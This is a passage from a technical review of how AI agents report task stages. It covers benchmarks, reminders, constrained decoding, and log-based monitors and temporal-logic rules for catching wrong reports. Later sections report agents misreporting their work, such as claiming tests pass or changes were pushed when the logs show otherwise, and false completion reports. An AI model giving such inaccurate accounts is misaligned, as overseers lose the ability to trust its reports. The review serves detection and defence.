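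Most StageIF errors therefore probably don't happen because the model doesn't know the stage. But most of those errors were missing tags and tool calls, and a hint about the value can't correct a missing tag. Wang and colleagues did not try the hint on τ²-bench, where most mid-task errors were well-formed tags with the wrong stage, so losing track of the stage remains a plausible cause of the stale values there.

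### Losing track when the state keeps changing

Models can lose track of a changing situation. In *DSV-Mem*, Zhong, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 questions about worksheets, dashboards and designs that a user had revised over a long conversation. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 39.6% correctly, or 43.4% with a prompt that told it to watch for differences between versions. People scored 81.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

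Most of the errors came from combining the revisions incorrectly, and few came from misread images or arithmetic mistakes. Lost or merged updates made up 30% of all errors, and out-of-date values made up another 27.1%.

The length of the conversation had little effect on accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues added up to 96,000 tokens of irrelevant text, accuracy stayed between 45.3% and 48.3%. When they instead removed the changes to the value in question, accuracy on three types of question rose from 52.7% to 95.9%. A large gain was to be expected, since the model no longer had any revisions to combine. But accuracy also generally fell as the number of relevant updates rose, which also suggests that the errors come more from tracking updates than from length.

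These errors resemble the stale values on τ²-bench, where runs with every mid-task report wrong were most common in tasks with several faults. However, reporting a stage takes far less detail than answering a question about a revised worksheet. To rule out READY, the model needs only the information that something has changed. StageIF's results also don't rule out this kind of confusion in longer work, because its two-step tasks may be too short to cause it.

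### Reminders help with omissions

The pattern of errors in StageIF is evidence against simple forgetting, because models usually get the final report right even though it comes furthest from the instruction. The preliminary study suggests that omissions don't all have the same cause. One endpoint omitted the tag in all 77 scored repeats, another omitted it in some scenarios but not others, and others varied from one repeat to the next.

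To test forgetting more directly, Wang and colleagues added a system message immediately before the model's turn, with instructions to add the tag if replying in words and to leave it out if calling a tool. The table shows the results for seven deployments at READY and POST_OBS.

| Outcome | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call in place of a report | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Reply without a tag | 25.4% | 16.6% |
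| Malformed tag | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Correct report | 11.4% | 14.0% |

The reminder cut missing tags by about a third, but correct reports rose by only 2.6 points, partly because malformed tags became more common. Results varied by model. The deployment that benefited most gained 9.3 points across all five checkpoints, or 11.7 points counting only those where a report was due. Another lost 3.7 points. A reminder is easy to add and worth trying on a model that mostly replies without the tag, but it does little for one that calls tools instead of replying.

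Reminders looked much more effective in an earlier study of single replies. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule along with another task, such as arithmetic. Compliance fell most for rules that applied at the end of the reply. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a rule to end with a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points when it also had to solve an arithmetic problem. Compliance fell much less for rules that prohibited something, such as commas. When the prompt put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder, compliance across all the rules was 90–100%.

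A stage tag is also an end-of-reply rule, but this result is weak evidence that stage reporting could improve more than it did in StageIF. The models in Mittal's study had no tools, so they couldn't make StageIF's most common error. The comparison also favors the reminder, because only the prompts without it included the original writing task on top of the extra work. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the model less to do.

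### Duties that come due later

A stage report is a small example of prospective memory, psychologists' term for remembering to do something at the right moment, as opposed to recalling a fact when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds of memory using the same conversations. In one example, the user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later says, "I've arrived." The model should remind the user about the cello without being asked.

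GPT-4o answered a direct question at the end of the conversation at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it gave the reminder in over 90% of the shortest conversations but under 40% of the longest. The model could still retrieve the fact but often failed to use it unprompted.

Most TriggerBench users never ask for a reminder, whereas the stage instruction is explicit, so the closest comparison is a variant in which the user did ask. In tasks about objects and settings that change, GPT-4.1 then gave the reminder 100% of the time, up from 57.4% when the user hadn't asked. The figure was 60.2% if the user's last message also contained another request. A model can therefore still overlook an explicit instruction when it has more immediate work, much as it can overlook a stage report when a tool call is the obvious next step.

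More frequent reminders can also make a model act when nothing is due. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, simulated a week in which agents had to carry out 81 delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00, while making other everyday choices. They scored each agent by its F1, which penalizes both missed tasks and unnecessary actions:

```
F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + unnecessary actions + missed tasks)
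```

Across eight models, the ordinary agent had an average F1 of 60.0%. An automatic prompt every 30 simulated minutes, suggesting that the agent check for new information, raised the success rate from 37.5% to 47.2% on tasks whose details had changed. But unnecessary actions rose from 199 to 489, and the average F1 fell to 57.8%. The best setup, which let the agent decide whether to turn the prompts on, reached 65.1%.

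In a stage report, an unnecessary action would be a tag where none belongs. A developer who adds a reminder should therefore count stray tags as well as missing ones, especially if the runtime acts on every tag.

### A plain sentence is no easier than a tag

To find out whether the machine-readable format was the problem, Wang and colleagues tested nine deployments on the same conversations with three instructions. The first was to end only the final reply with `<sig>done</sig>`. The second was to add a sentence at the end of each reply based on a tool result, stating whether the task was complete or still in progress. The third was to use the usual stage tag.

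| Duty | All points where due | With a reminder | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mark | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Status sentence | 43.7% | 50.2% | 100.0% |
| Stage tag | 57.4% | 61.0% | 97.8% |

The sentence did worse than the tag overall, even though it used ordinary language and offered only two choices. A stricter scoring rule lowers its score further, to 29.1%. Before completion, the models wrote a correct stage tag at 43.7% of checkpoints, while the averages in the table imply about 25% for the sentence.

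An inability to write tags can't explain these results. Formatting causes some errors, but it isn't the main reason that reports go missing mid-task.

The 99.0% score for the final mark covers only replies where the mark was due, at the end of the work. All three duties scored at least 97.8% there, so the score doesn't show that the final mark is much easier than the others. A developer who only needs to know when the work is finished might still prefer a single final mark, but should first check how often the model writes it too early, which the 99.0% doesn't measure.

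### Reasoning changes the type of error

Wang and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering did little to make them report when a report was due. They compared reasoning on and off in four deployments where they could confirm that the setting worked. The rate of reports before completion changed by between –12.5 and +7.5 points, while the gaps to be closed were 52 to 88 points.

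In one deployment, reasoning cut omissions from 36.9% to 20.6% of outcomes but raised tool calls in place of reports from 21.4% to 39.7%. Tags where none was due became 12.3 percentage points more common in one deployment. The reasoning tested was fairly brief, averaging 114–218 characters per reply, so much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

The τ²-bench results also show that a model can report the right stage with little or no visible reasoning. gpt-6-astra returned reasoning tokens on only 1.0% of its calls, yet it named the right stage at every mid-task checkpoint once its replies were unwrapped. grok-4.6 returned them on 99% of its calls and was right at roughly half of those checkpoints. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

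In other work, the benefits of reasoning depend on the task and the model. More reasoning effort had little effect in DSV-Mem. In Zhang and colleagues' study of text-borne and owned state, reasoning on every turn made text-borne state reliable only for a frontier model.

In TriggerBench, GPT-5.2 gave 94.9% of the necessary reminders with high reasoning effort and 77.2% without reasoning. But under either setting, it stayed silent in only about 43–44% of the cases where it should have. Too little reasoning may therefore contribute to agents missing required actions, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general explanation for wrong stage reports.

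### When the next step is a tool call

Neither the reminder nor reasoning solved the problem at READY and POST_OBS, where the agent has to write a message before its next tool call. Wang and colleagues suggest that reporting competes with continuing to act. The InternVL agent behaved similarly when it reached its goal and kept moving instead of reporting.

Reporting doesn't seem to interfere with writing a useful reply. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with and without the reporting rule and found no detectable difference in how useful the text was in six of nine deployments. With the rule, two deployments scored higher and one scored 6.5 points lower.

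If acting competes with reporting, removing the opportunity to act should produce more reports. Wang and colleagues tested this once the first of two steps was done. In the meeting task, the equivalent would be to remove the notification tool after the meeting has moved and add a note to the tool result saying that another system will send the notices. Nobody has sent them yet, so the true stage is still POST_OBS.

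Across nine deployments, the share of replies with a tag rose from 30.7% to 75.8%, but false reports of COMPLETED rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of all replies. The share with any other tag, including the correct one, fell from 24.5% to 11.4%, so fewer replies could have been right.

The false reports may come from an ambiguity in the word "completed". The prompt defined it as meaning that the task is finished, but did not say whether the task was only the agent's part or also included the work of other systems. If another system will send the notices, the agent has nothing left to do, and a model could reasonably use COMPLETED to mean that its own part is over. The rise to 64.4% is therefore not good evidence that the models believed the participants had received their notices.

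On τ²-bench, gpt-6-astra did the opposite and never wrote COMPLETED after a hand-off. A prompt could avoid both problems with a separate value, such as DELEGATED, for work handed to someone else. This change seems sensible, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

Removing the tool and reassigning the work at the same time also makes it impossible to tell which change had the effect. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with eight deployments that varied the two changes separately, and also varied whether the tool result suggested success or a problem. They tested all eight combinations in three wordings.

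Removing the tool was the only change that didn't reduce correct reports in any deployment. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 18.7 points, and five of the eight were clearly larger than zero. Removing the tool also led to more false reports of COMPLETED, because it produced more tags, some with right values and some with wrong ones. Assigning the step to another system also increased both tags and false reports of COMPLETED, but its effect on correct reports was mixed.

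Competition between acting and reporting is the best-supported explanation tested in StageIF. It can't explain every error, since some deployments mostly reply but leave out the tag. The remedy is to remove the agent's tools, but an agent usually needs them. A runtime could remove them only for a turn when it needs a report, though it would then have to check the tag's value.

### Asking for the stage separately

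A developer can also ask for the stage after the reply. Wang and colleagues took 1,677 useful replies that lacked the tag, drawn from three deployments, and had the model continue each one from where it stopped. The model produced the correct tag 45.1% of the time. When it produced a tag, the tag was almost always right (756 of 763).

A separate request that asked only for the stage worked much better. The models named a stage in all 2,654 requests, and 98.12% of the answers were correct. Of the 1,677 replies used in the first test, the separate request recovered the stage for 896 where the continuation had failed, and it also succeeded wherever the continuation had.

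These models could evidently name the stage when that was their only task, but the true stage was NEEDS_INFO in every case. A model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show that the models could tell the four stages apart. It also doesn't cover READY or POST_OBS, where reports most often failed.

Asking again didn't help when the original report was wrong. In a separate test with six deployments, the models had written COMPLETED when the true stage was POST_OBS. The researchers put the same question to them 820 times, and every answer was COMPLETED. Removing the models' earlier tags raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6% in any deployment, so the models weren't simply copying those tags.

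The models may have answered so consistently because they interpreted COMPLETED differently from the researchers, which repeating the question wouldn't correct. A mistaken but stable judgment about the task could also explain the consistency. Either way, asking again is a reasonable way to recover a missing tag, though it requires another model call. It doesn't verify an existing tag, because getting the same answer twice is little evidence that the answer is correct.

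### Evidence from inside models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, could help explain why a direct question sometimes works. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes on models that read about objects moving between boxes and then had to name the contents of one box.

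In CodeLlama-13B, probes could identify the objects in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%, with chance at about 12%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts once the question is clear, rather than keeping an updated record of all the boxes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) similarly found signs that models apply a swap between boxes when they retrieve the answer, without first updating a record of the whole situation.

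If newer models handle tasks in this way, a separate question about the stage might prompt them to gather facts that they hadn't combined while writing the reply. A simpler explanation is that the model has no other task when it answers the question. This fits better with the limited effect of supplying the stage in StageIF.

A model can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction but still chose to move that way. Before the model reasoned about its move, probes could tell with 100% accuracy whether it had the key, which is unsurprising because the prompt contained this information.

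Okcu and colleagues also found that changing the activations gave them only limited control over the model's moves, so information that a probe can read may have little influence on behavior. Likewise, a model might represent POST_OBS internally and still report the stale stage, READY. To test this, researchers would need to probe a model as it writes a wrong tag, then change the relevant activations and see whether the tag changes. None of these three studies examined stage reports.

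## What constrained decoding and schema checks can and cannot fix

No prompt can guarantee that the model will include the tag and write it correctly. Constrained decoding limits what the model can write next, so it can ensure that a finished reply contains a complete tag with a permitted stage, but the stage can still be wrong. Constrained decoding can also have side effects, such as stopping an agent from calling tools.

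### From a schema to a mask

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick:

1. The developer writes a schema, such as one that requires a `stage` field with one of four values.
2. Software turns the schema into a pattern. According to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), the standard approach turns a list of values into alternatives, such as `NEEDS_INFO|READY|POST_OBS|COMPLETED`.
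3. The software compiles the pattern into a state machine that tracks what the model has written and what may follow. (This machine tracks a position in the text and has nothing to do with the stage of the task.)
4. At each position, the software masks every token that would break the pattern, which sets its probability to zero.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token.

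Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for the last two steps, which in words is:

```
new probability of an allowed token = old probability ÷ Z
new probability of any other token  = 0
Z = sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens
```

### A stale stage under different lists

Suppose the calendar tool has moved the meeting, so the true stage is POST_OBS, but the model assigns a higher probability to the stale value READY. The table treats each stage name as a single token.

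| Value | No constraint | List of four values | List without READY |
|---|---|---|---|
| READY | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 |
| POST_OBS | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| NEEDS_INFO or COMPLETED | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Anything else, such as IN_PROGRESS | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the output to the four listed values removes the invented stages, but READY is still twice as likely as POST_OBS because rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the ratio between two allowed values. Software that always picks the most likely token would write READY every time.

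If the software samples instead, the constraint raises the chance of a correct report from 24% to 30%, but it also raises the chance of a false report with a permitted value from 56% to 70%. Without the constraint, a runtime could have rejected IN_PROGRESS with a format check, but the constraint turns some of those errors into false reports that pass the check.

Removing READY from the list of allowed values makes POST_OBS the most likely value. But the program can remove READY only if it has a record that something has already changed. If it also has a record of which steps remain, it can determine the stage without the model. When the list has only one value, that value has a probability of 1 regardless of the model's original probabilities, so the model's report adds no information.

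Shorter lists are most useful when the program tracks only part of the state. A phone company's program might record that the agent has changed a setting but not whether the customer's phone now works. It could rule out the two early stages and let the model choose between POST_OBS and COMPLETED. That might correct many of the stale values in τ²-bench conversations, but it could also turn a stale report into a premature completion, which could end the task. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to READY, 0.25 to COMPLETED and 0.15 to POST_OBS, removing READY raises COMPLETED to 0.625.

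Stage names that span several tokens add another risk. Suppose the model gives COMPLETED_STEP_1 a probability of 0.50, POST_OBS 0.45 and COMPLETED 0.05. The first two are both reasonable after the move, but the schema permits only POST_OBS and COMPLETED. The mask allows the opening COMPLETED, which has a combined probability of 0.55, and then blocks `_STEP_1`, so the model reports the whole task as complete 55% of the time. If the software compared only the full permitted names, COMPLETED would have a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%.

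*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim for the second result but only approximate it in practice. For a stage report, it is easier to choose names that aren't prefixes of other plausible answers.

A program can also change the list of permitted values as the agent works. The memory system in *To Know is to Construct* (2026) adds values as new concepts come up in conversation. *Trie Automata* reports that compiling a very large list can take the standard method 25–50 seconds, but four stages allow only 15 possible lists, so a program could compile them all in advance. It would still have to choose the right list for each model call, because constrained decoding works within a single call, as *Agentproof* (2026) points out. With a fixed list, a model can still report READY in one reply and COMPLETED in the next.

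### Valid output from small models

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling a function. Four of the models sometimes broke the schema when decoding was unconstrained. Every output was valid with either of two constraint tools, Outlines and XGrammar. The table gives the results in percent, with XGrammar as the constraint.

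| Model | Valid, free | Valid, constrained | Content accuracy, free | Content accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.7 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9 | 100 | 87.1 | 94.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9 | 100 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With so few tasks, 78.6% means three invalid outputs and 92.9% means one, so the constraint fixed eight outputs in total. It also improved some of the content. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98". The schema required numbers, and the numbers they then wrote were correct.

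Other errors remained. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without the constraint, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. A stricter schema could have required both calls, but it couldn't have ensured that the email was useful. Under XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Similarly, a schema could require an agent to call the notification tool but couldn't ensure that it sent the participants the right time.

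A constraint can also make the content slightly worse. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning text into JSON, a grammar raised the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that fit the schema from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the share that exactly matched the expected answer fell from 38.4% to 34.3%. The constraint software also didn't support 53 of the 851 test schemas. These used features that a list of four stages doesn't need, such as a rule that list items must be unique.

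### Requiring a report without blocking the agent

In StageIF, a schema that required a stage in every reply would eliminate missing and malformed tags, as long as the model finished its replies. But some of the recovered reports would name the wrong stage. The most common error, calling a tool instead of reporting a stage, would need a different remedy.

On τ²-bench, the schema would help most with the four deployments that mostly left out the tag. Malformed tags were rare on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found none in nine of the eleven deployments that ran the full set of tasks, and the other two wrapped their replies in JSON. A developer could prevent that mismatch with the parser by using the same schema to generate and read the reply. Most of the other mid-task errors already had a permitted value, so restricting the tag to a fixed list of values wouldn't prevent them.

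Requiring a stage in every reply also puts a tag in replies that shouldn't have one, such as a goodbye. A developer could add a value such as NO_REPORT, but small models may not choose it when they should. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested a similar choice by asking three small Qwen3 models, in English and Korean, to pick one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool was suitable.

Limiting the models to those eleven answers made them better at picking a tool when they needed one. But compared with free answers, it made them clearly worse at declining to use one in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly better in none. Lee also examined 698 cases in which adding the list turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of these, the earlier answer had been unreadable, so the list mostly repaired the output and did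 little for the model's judgment.

A schema can stop an agent from calling its tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a deployed agent after they turned on a JSON schema for its output. They reproduced the problem in several open-weight models that could call tools without the schema and follow the schema without tools. These models begin a tool call with special markup, which the mask blocked because the schema permitted only JSON. The agent then answered in valid JSON without the information it needed. In the meeting task, such an agent might report that it had moved the meeting when it hadn't.

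Enforcing the schema throughout would also eliminate StageIF's most common error, but only by blocking correct tool calls too. Li and colleagues instead propose two passes, in which the model first uses its tools without the schema, then writes its reply with the schema enforced. In their tests, this restored tool calls and kept the replies valid. But the method doesn't make an agent stop and report between two actions, so during the first pass the agent could still move the meeting and notify everyone without asking.

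### The disputed cost of formats

Researchers disagree about how much a required format reduces the quality of a model's other work, and about whether asking for the format or enforcing it causes the drop. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on math, science and logic questions in four formats.

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
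| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the drop in scores came from asking for the format. Enforcing it made far more replies valid but lowered scores by another 1.6 points. Validity may have stayed below 100% because some replies ran out of tokens. Three newer commercial models, including claude-haiku-4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

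Verma found the reverse on 200 school math problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the models differ so much, developers can't rely on either result for a model they haven't tested.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding shouldn't itself reduce accuracy if the schema permits the correct answer and the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning stay the same. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each permitted output by Z, the total probability of all permitted outputs. Z is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't lower the correct answer's probability. In their tests on models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, constrained output consistently matched or beat unconstrained output.

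Part of the advantage of constrained decoding comes from strict scoring. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on school math in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with constrained decoding, because almost none of its unconstrained answers met the required format. The scorer rejected valid JSON inside a code block, which many programs would accept.

Other gains came from ruling out wrong answers. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Requiring exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while requiring only the JSON format made no difference. Restricting the output to a fixed list of stages helps less, because the stages that models most often confuse are all on the list.

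The argument also fails if the schema excludes the correct answer, as when a program wrongly removes POST_OBS from the list. A schema can also reduce accuracy by requiring different words from those in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews Positive or Negative, then allowed only substitutes such as Good and Bad. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the original labels to 85.8% with the substitutes. A schema should therefore use the same stage names as the prompt.

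Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to solve hard math problems and fill in a detailed JSON structure at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in prose and 88.7% in JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku had lost no accuracy in *The Format Tax*, where the structure was simpler. Much of its loss in Fan's test came from replies that hit the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a generous length limit.

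A stage report adds only one short field to an ordinary reply, so it probably reduces reply quality much less than the output constraints in these tests did. In StageIF, the reporting rule rarely made replies less useful.

### Writing the stage last

A model writes the fields of a JSON object in order. If `stage` comes first, the model has to choose it before writing anything about the task. A better order might be:

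```
{"reply": "The meeting is now on Friday at 14:00. Shall I notify everyone?",
 "remaining": ["notify participants"],
 "stage": "POST_OBS"}
```

The evidence for answering first and formatting afterwards comes mainly from math. When Fan let models solve each problem freely before converting the solution to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini 87%. Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with free reasoning followed by a short JSON answer, both with constraints. On school math, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% when it reasoned inside the JSON field and 75.8% when it reasoned freely first. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was only half a point.

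Changing the field order alone is unlikely to correct many stage reports, because StageIF already puts the tag at the end. But ordinary code can detect a contradiction when the `remaining` field lists a step while the stage reads COMPLETED. This check will miss the error if the model also leaves the notices out of `remaining`.

A report at the end is also the first part lost when a reply is too long. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies its constraint only after the model finishes reasoning, so a model that uses up its tokens while reasoning returns an empty answer. The runtime should treat an empty answer as a missing report.

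### What a provider's settings enforce

Developers using a hosted model depend on the provider's output settings, which differ in what they guarantee. Fan compared several of these settings using GPT-4o-mini on hard math problems.

| Method | What it enforces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | Nothing | 60% |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON with any fields | 51% |
| Prompt that describes a detailed schema | Nothing | 34% |
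| Forced function call | A call to the answer tool | 10% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance. JSON mode would accept `{"progress": "nearly there"}`, so it doesn't guarantee a stage report. A setting that enforces a particular schema is more useful. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that grammars built from a specific schema produced better results than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no constraint.

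A forced function call would suit stage reports well. The runtime could define a `report_stage` tool, with the four stages as its only possible arguments, and require a call to it after each reply. Models scored 10% in Fan's test because they wrote only the tool's arguments, which left them little room to reason. Naming a stage takes much less work, and models nearly always did it correctly when asked separately, though only NEEDS_INFO was tested that way.

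JSON is also a safer choice than XML when a provider enforces the format. Of the four commercial models in *The Format Tax*, only OpenAI's two could have a format other than JSON enforced. One of them, gpt-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on math with enforced XML because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answers belonged. With enforced JSON, its math score rose slightly.

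### Checking a report and asking again

A runtime can also check each report after the model writes it and prompt the model again if the check fails. The next table compares this method with the others.

| Failure | Schema that requires a stage | Format check with retries | Separate request limited to four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Removed if the reply is complete | Reduced | Removed if the answer is complete |
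| Malformed report | Removed if the reply is complete | Reduced | Removed if the answer is complete |
| Action in place of a report | Remains, unless the schema blocks all tool calls | Remains | Remains if the request comes after the action |
| Wrong value | Remains | Remains | May remain |
| Report when none is due | Becomes certain | Remains | Avoided only if the program knows when to ask |

Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, outline a loop that combines several of these methods. A small model answers under a schema, a program validates the answer, and another small model tries to repair it if it fails. After a set number of failed attempts, a larger model takes over. The design's performance figures are illustrative, so they aren't evidence that it works.

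Retries work best when failures are random. If a model omitted the tag in 25% of its replies and each attempt were independent, one retry would leave 6.3% without a tag and two would leave 1.6%. But when a model omits the tag every time, as one endpoint did in the preliminary study, the same request will probably fail again. A runtime needs a limit on retries. Each retry should ask only for the stage, because repeating the whole turn might make the agent send the notices twice.

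A wrong value in the correct format passes a format check, so it doesn't trigger a retry. To catch the error, the validator needs information from outside the reply. For example, if a record shows that the calendar tool has moved the meeting, the stage can't be READY, and the runtime can include that fact in its next request. Repeating the question without new information is unlikely to help, since models tend to repeat wrong answers. If the last attempt fails, the runtime should record the stage as unknown so that other programs don't treat an unfinished task as complete.

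## Finding wrong reports in logs and live runs

Outside a benchmark, nobody supplies the true stage, so a developer has to compare each report with the program's other records. Simple rules catch many wrong reports, but only if the log is complete. *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends logging everything from the first trigger to the final outcome, including model calls, tool use, human approvals and database writes.

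### Four rules and a short log

Suppose the agent in the meeting task must give a stage and an iteration number on every turn, including turns when it calls a tool. (StageIF prohibits tags on those turns.) A developer could check its reports with four rules.

| Check | Rule for the meeting task |
|---|---|
| Permitted move | READY can't follow POST_OBS, and only COMPLETED can follow COMPLETED until the user makes a new request |
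| Counter | The iteration number is one more than the number of earlier turns |
| Receipts | COMPLETED needs a receipt for both steps, POST_OBS for one of them and READY for neither |
| Same turn | COMPLETED can't accompany a tool call, and NEEDS_INFO can't accompany a call that changes something |

The example below applies the checks to an invented log. The receipt check uses only receipts from earlier turns, because the model writes its report before the tool runs.

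| Turn | Event | Report | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the meeting | 1, NEEDS_INFO | – |
| 2 | The agent proposes Friday at 14:00 and the user agrees | 2, READY | – |
| 3 | The agent moves the meeting | 3, NEEDS_INFO | Same turn |
| 4 | The agent says everyone has been told, and the user replies that nobody has | 4, COMPLETED | Receipts |
| 5 | The agent offers to send the notices and the user agrees | 5, READY | Permitted move, receipts |
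| 6 | The agent sends the notices | 5, POST_OBS | Counter |
| 7 | The agent says that everything is done | 7, COMPLETED | – |

The last report passes every check but is false, because the notices gave the meeting's old time. The tool did send them, so the receipt is genuine. A rule comparing the notices' text with the calendar would catch the error, but the developer would have to think of it first.

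A forbidden move shows only that at least one of two reports is wrong. On turn 5, both are wrong. A model that wrote READY on every turn would never make a forbidden move, so looking for forbidden moves would miss its wrong reports. This is a serious gap because stale values were common on τ²-bench. The receipt check catches a stale READY, but it has no rule against a stale NEEDS_INFO because an agent can legitimately need information after its first change.

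A developer with many logs can look for patterns across them. hamel.dev suggests a table with the last successful state in the rows and the place of the first failure in the columns. This run would add one to the cell in the READY row and the calendar move column.

### When a receipt proves too little

Claims with no matching tool call are easy to find in real logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their tool calls in 5,851 sessions from real developers. One agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. Another wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files.

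A receipt for the wrong thing is harder to notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong branch and wrote "Done". *AgentSWE* includes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final file differed from every version it had run. A useful receipt therefore records what the step acted on, including the version. For the notices, that means the recipients and the time stated in the notice.

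Checking the claims in a final message also leaves most of the agent's actions unchecked. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the final message referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of the log. An agent that planned to send notices but skipped them might therefore still mention them.

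In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) propose a tool that links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, so a reviewer can follow the evidence. They demonstrate it on examples from data analysis and coding.

### Writing rules about order

Rules like those in the table become hard to maintain as a task grows. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For the meeting task, a developer could write:

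```
G (move_meeting → F notify_participants)
G (COMPLETED → notices_sent)
```

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first rule requires every move to lead to a notice eventually. The second permits COMPLETED only when a receipt for the notices exists. Elkoussy and Perez apply their rules to tool calls, not stage tags, but a program could log each tag as an event too.

In a live run, a monitor can't detect a violation of the first rule until the run ends, because the notice might still come, but the second rule is broken as soon as the model writes a false COMPLETED. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check rules of the first kind only in the finished log. The other rules can run before each tool call and can block it.

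Their compliance score gives each rule a weight:

```
compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)
```

If the ordering rule has a weight of 3 and two other rules have a weight of 1 each, an agent that breaks only the ordering rule scores 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on invented procedures with simple arithmetic tools. Checks on how often the agent called each tool passed 86–98% of the time, depending on the model, while checks on the overall order passed only 11–69%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the order checks. A broken rule can therefore be weak evidence of a wrong outcome, especially if the rule requires one order when several would work.

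Agents can also satisfy a rule by doing nothing, as empty replies did on some τ-bench tasks. When Elkoussy and Perez required every name in an answer to appear in some tool's output, refusals passed because they named nothing.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adds arithmetic to this kind of logic, so that a rule can check an iteration limit by comparing a running count of calls with a bound.

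### Learning the usual order from old runs

Instead of writing rules, a developer can derive a state machine from past logs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, do this in four steps:

1. Reduce each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. Arrange all the runs in a tree, in which runs with the same opening share a branch.
3. Merge every point in the tree that follows the same label.
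4. Drop any move that occurred only once, unless it is the only way onward.

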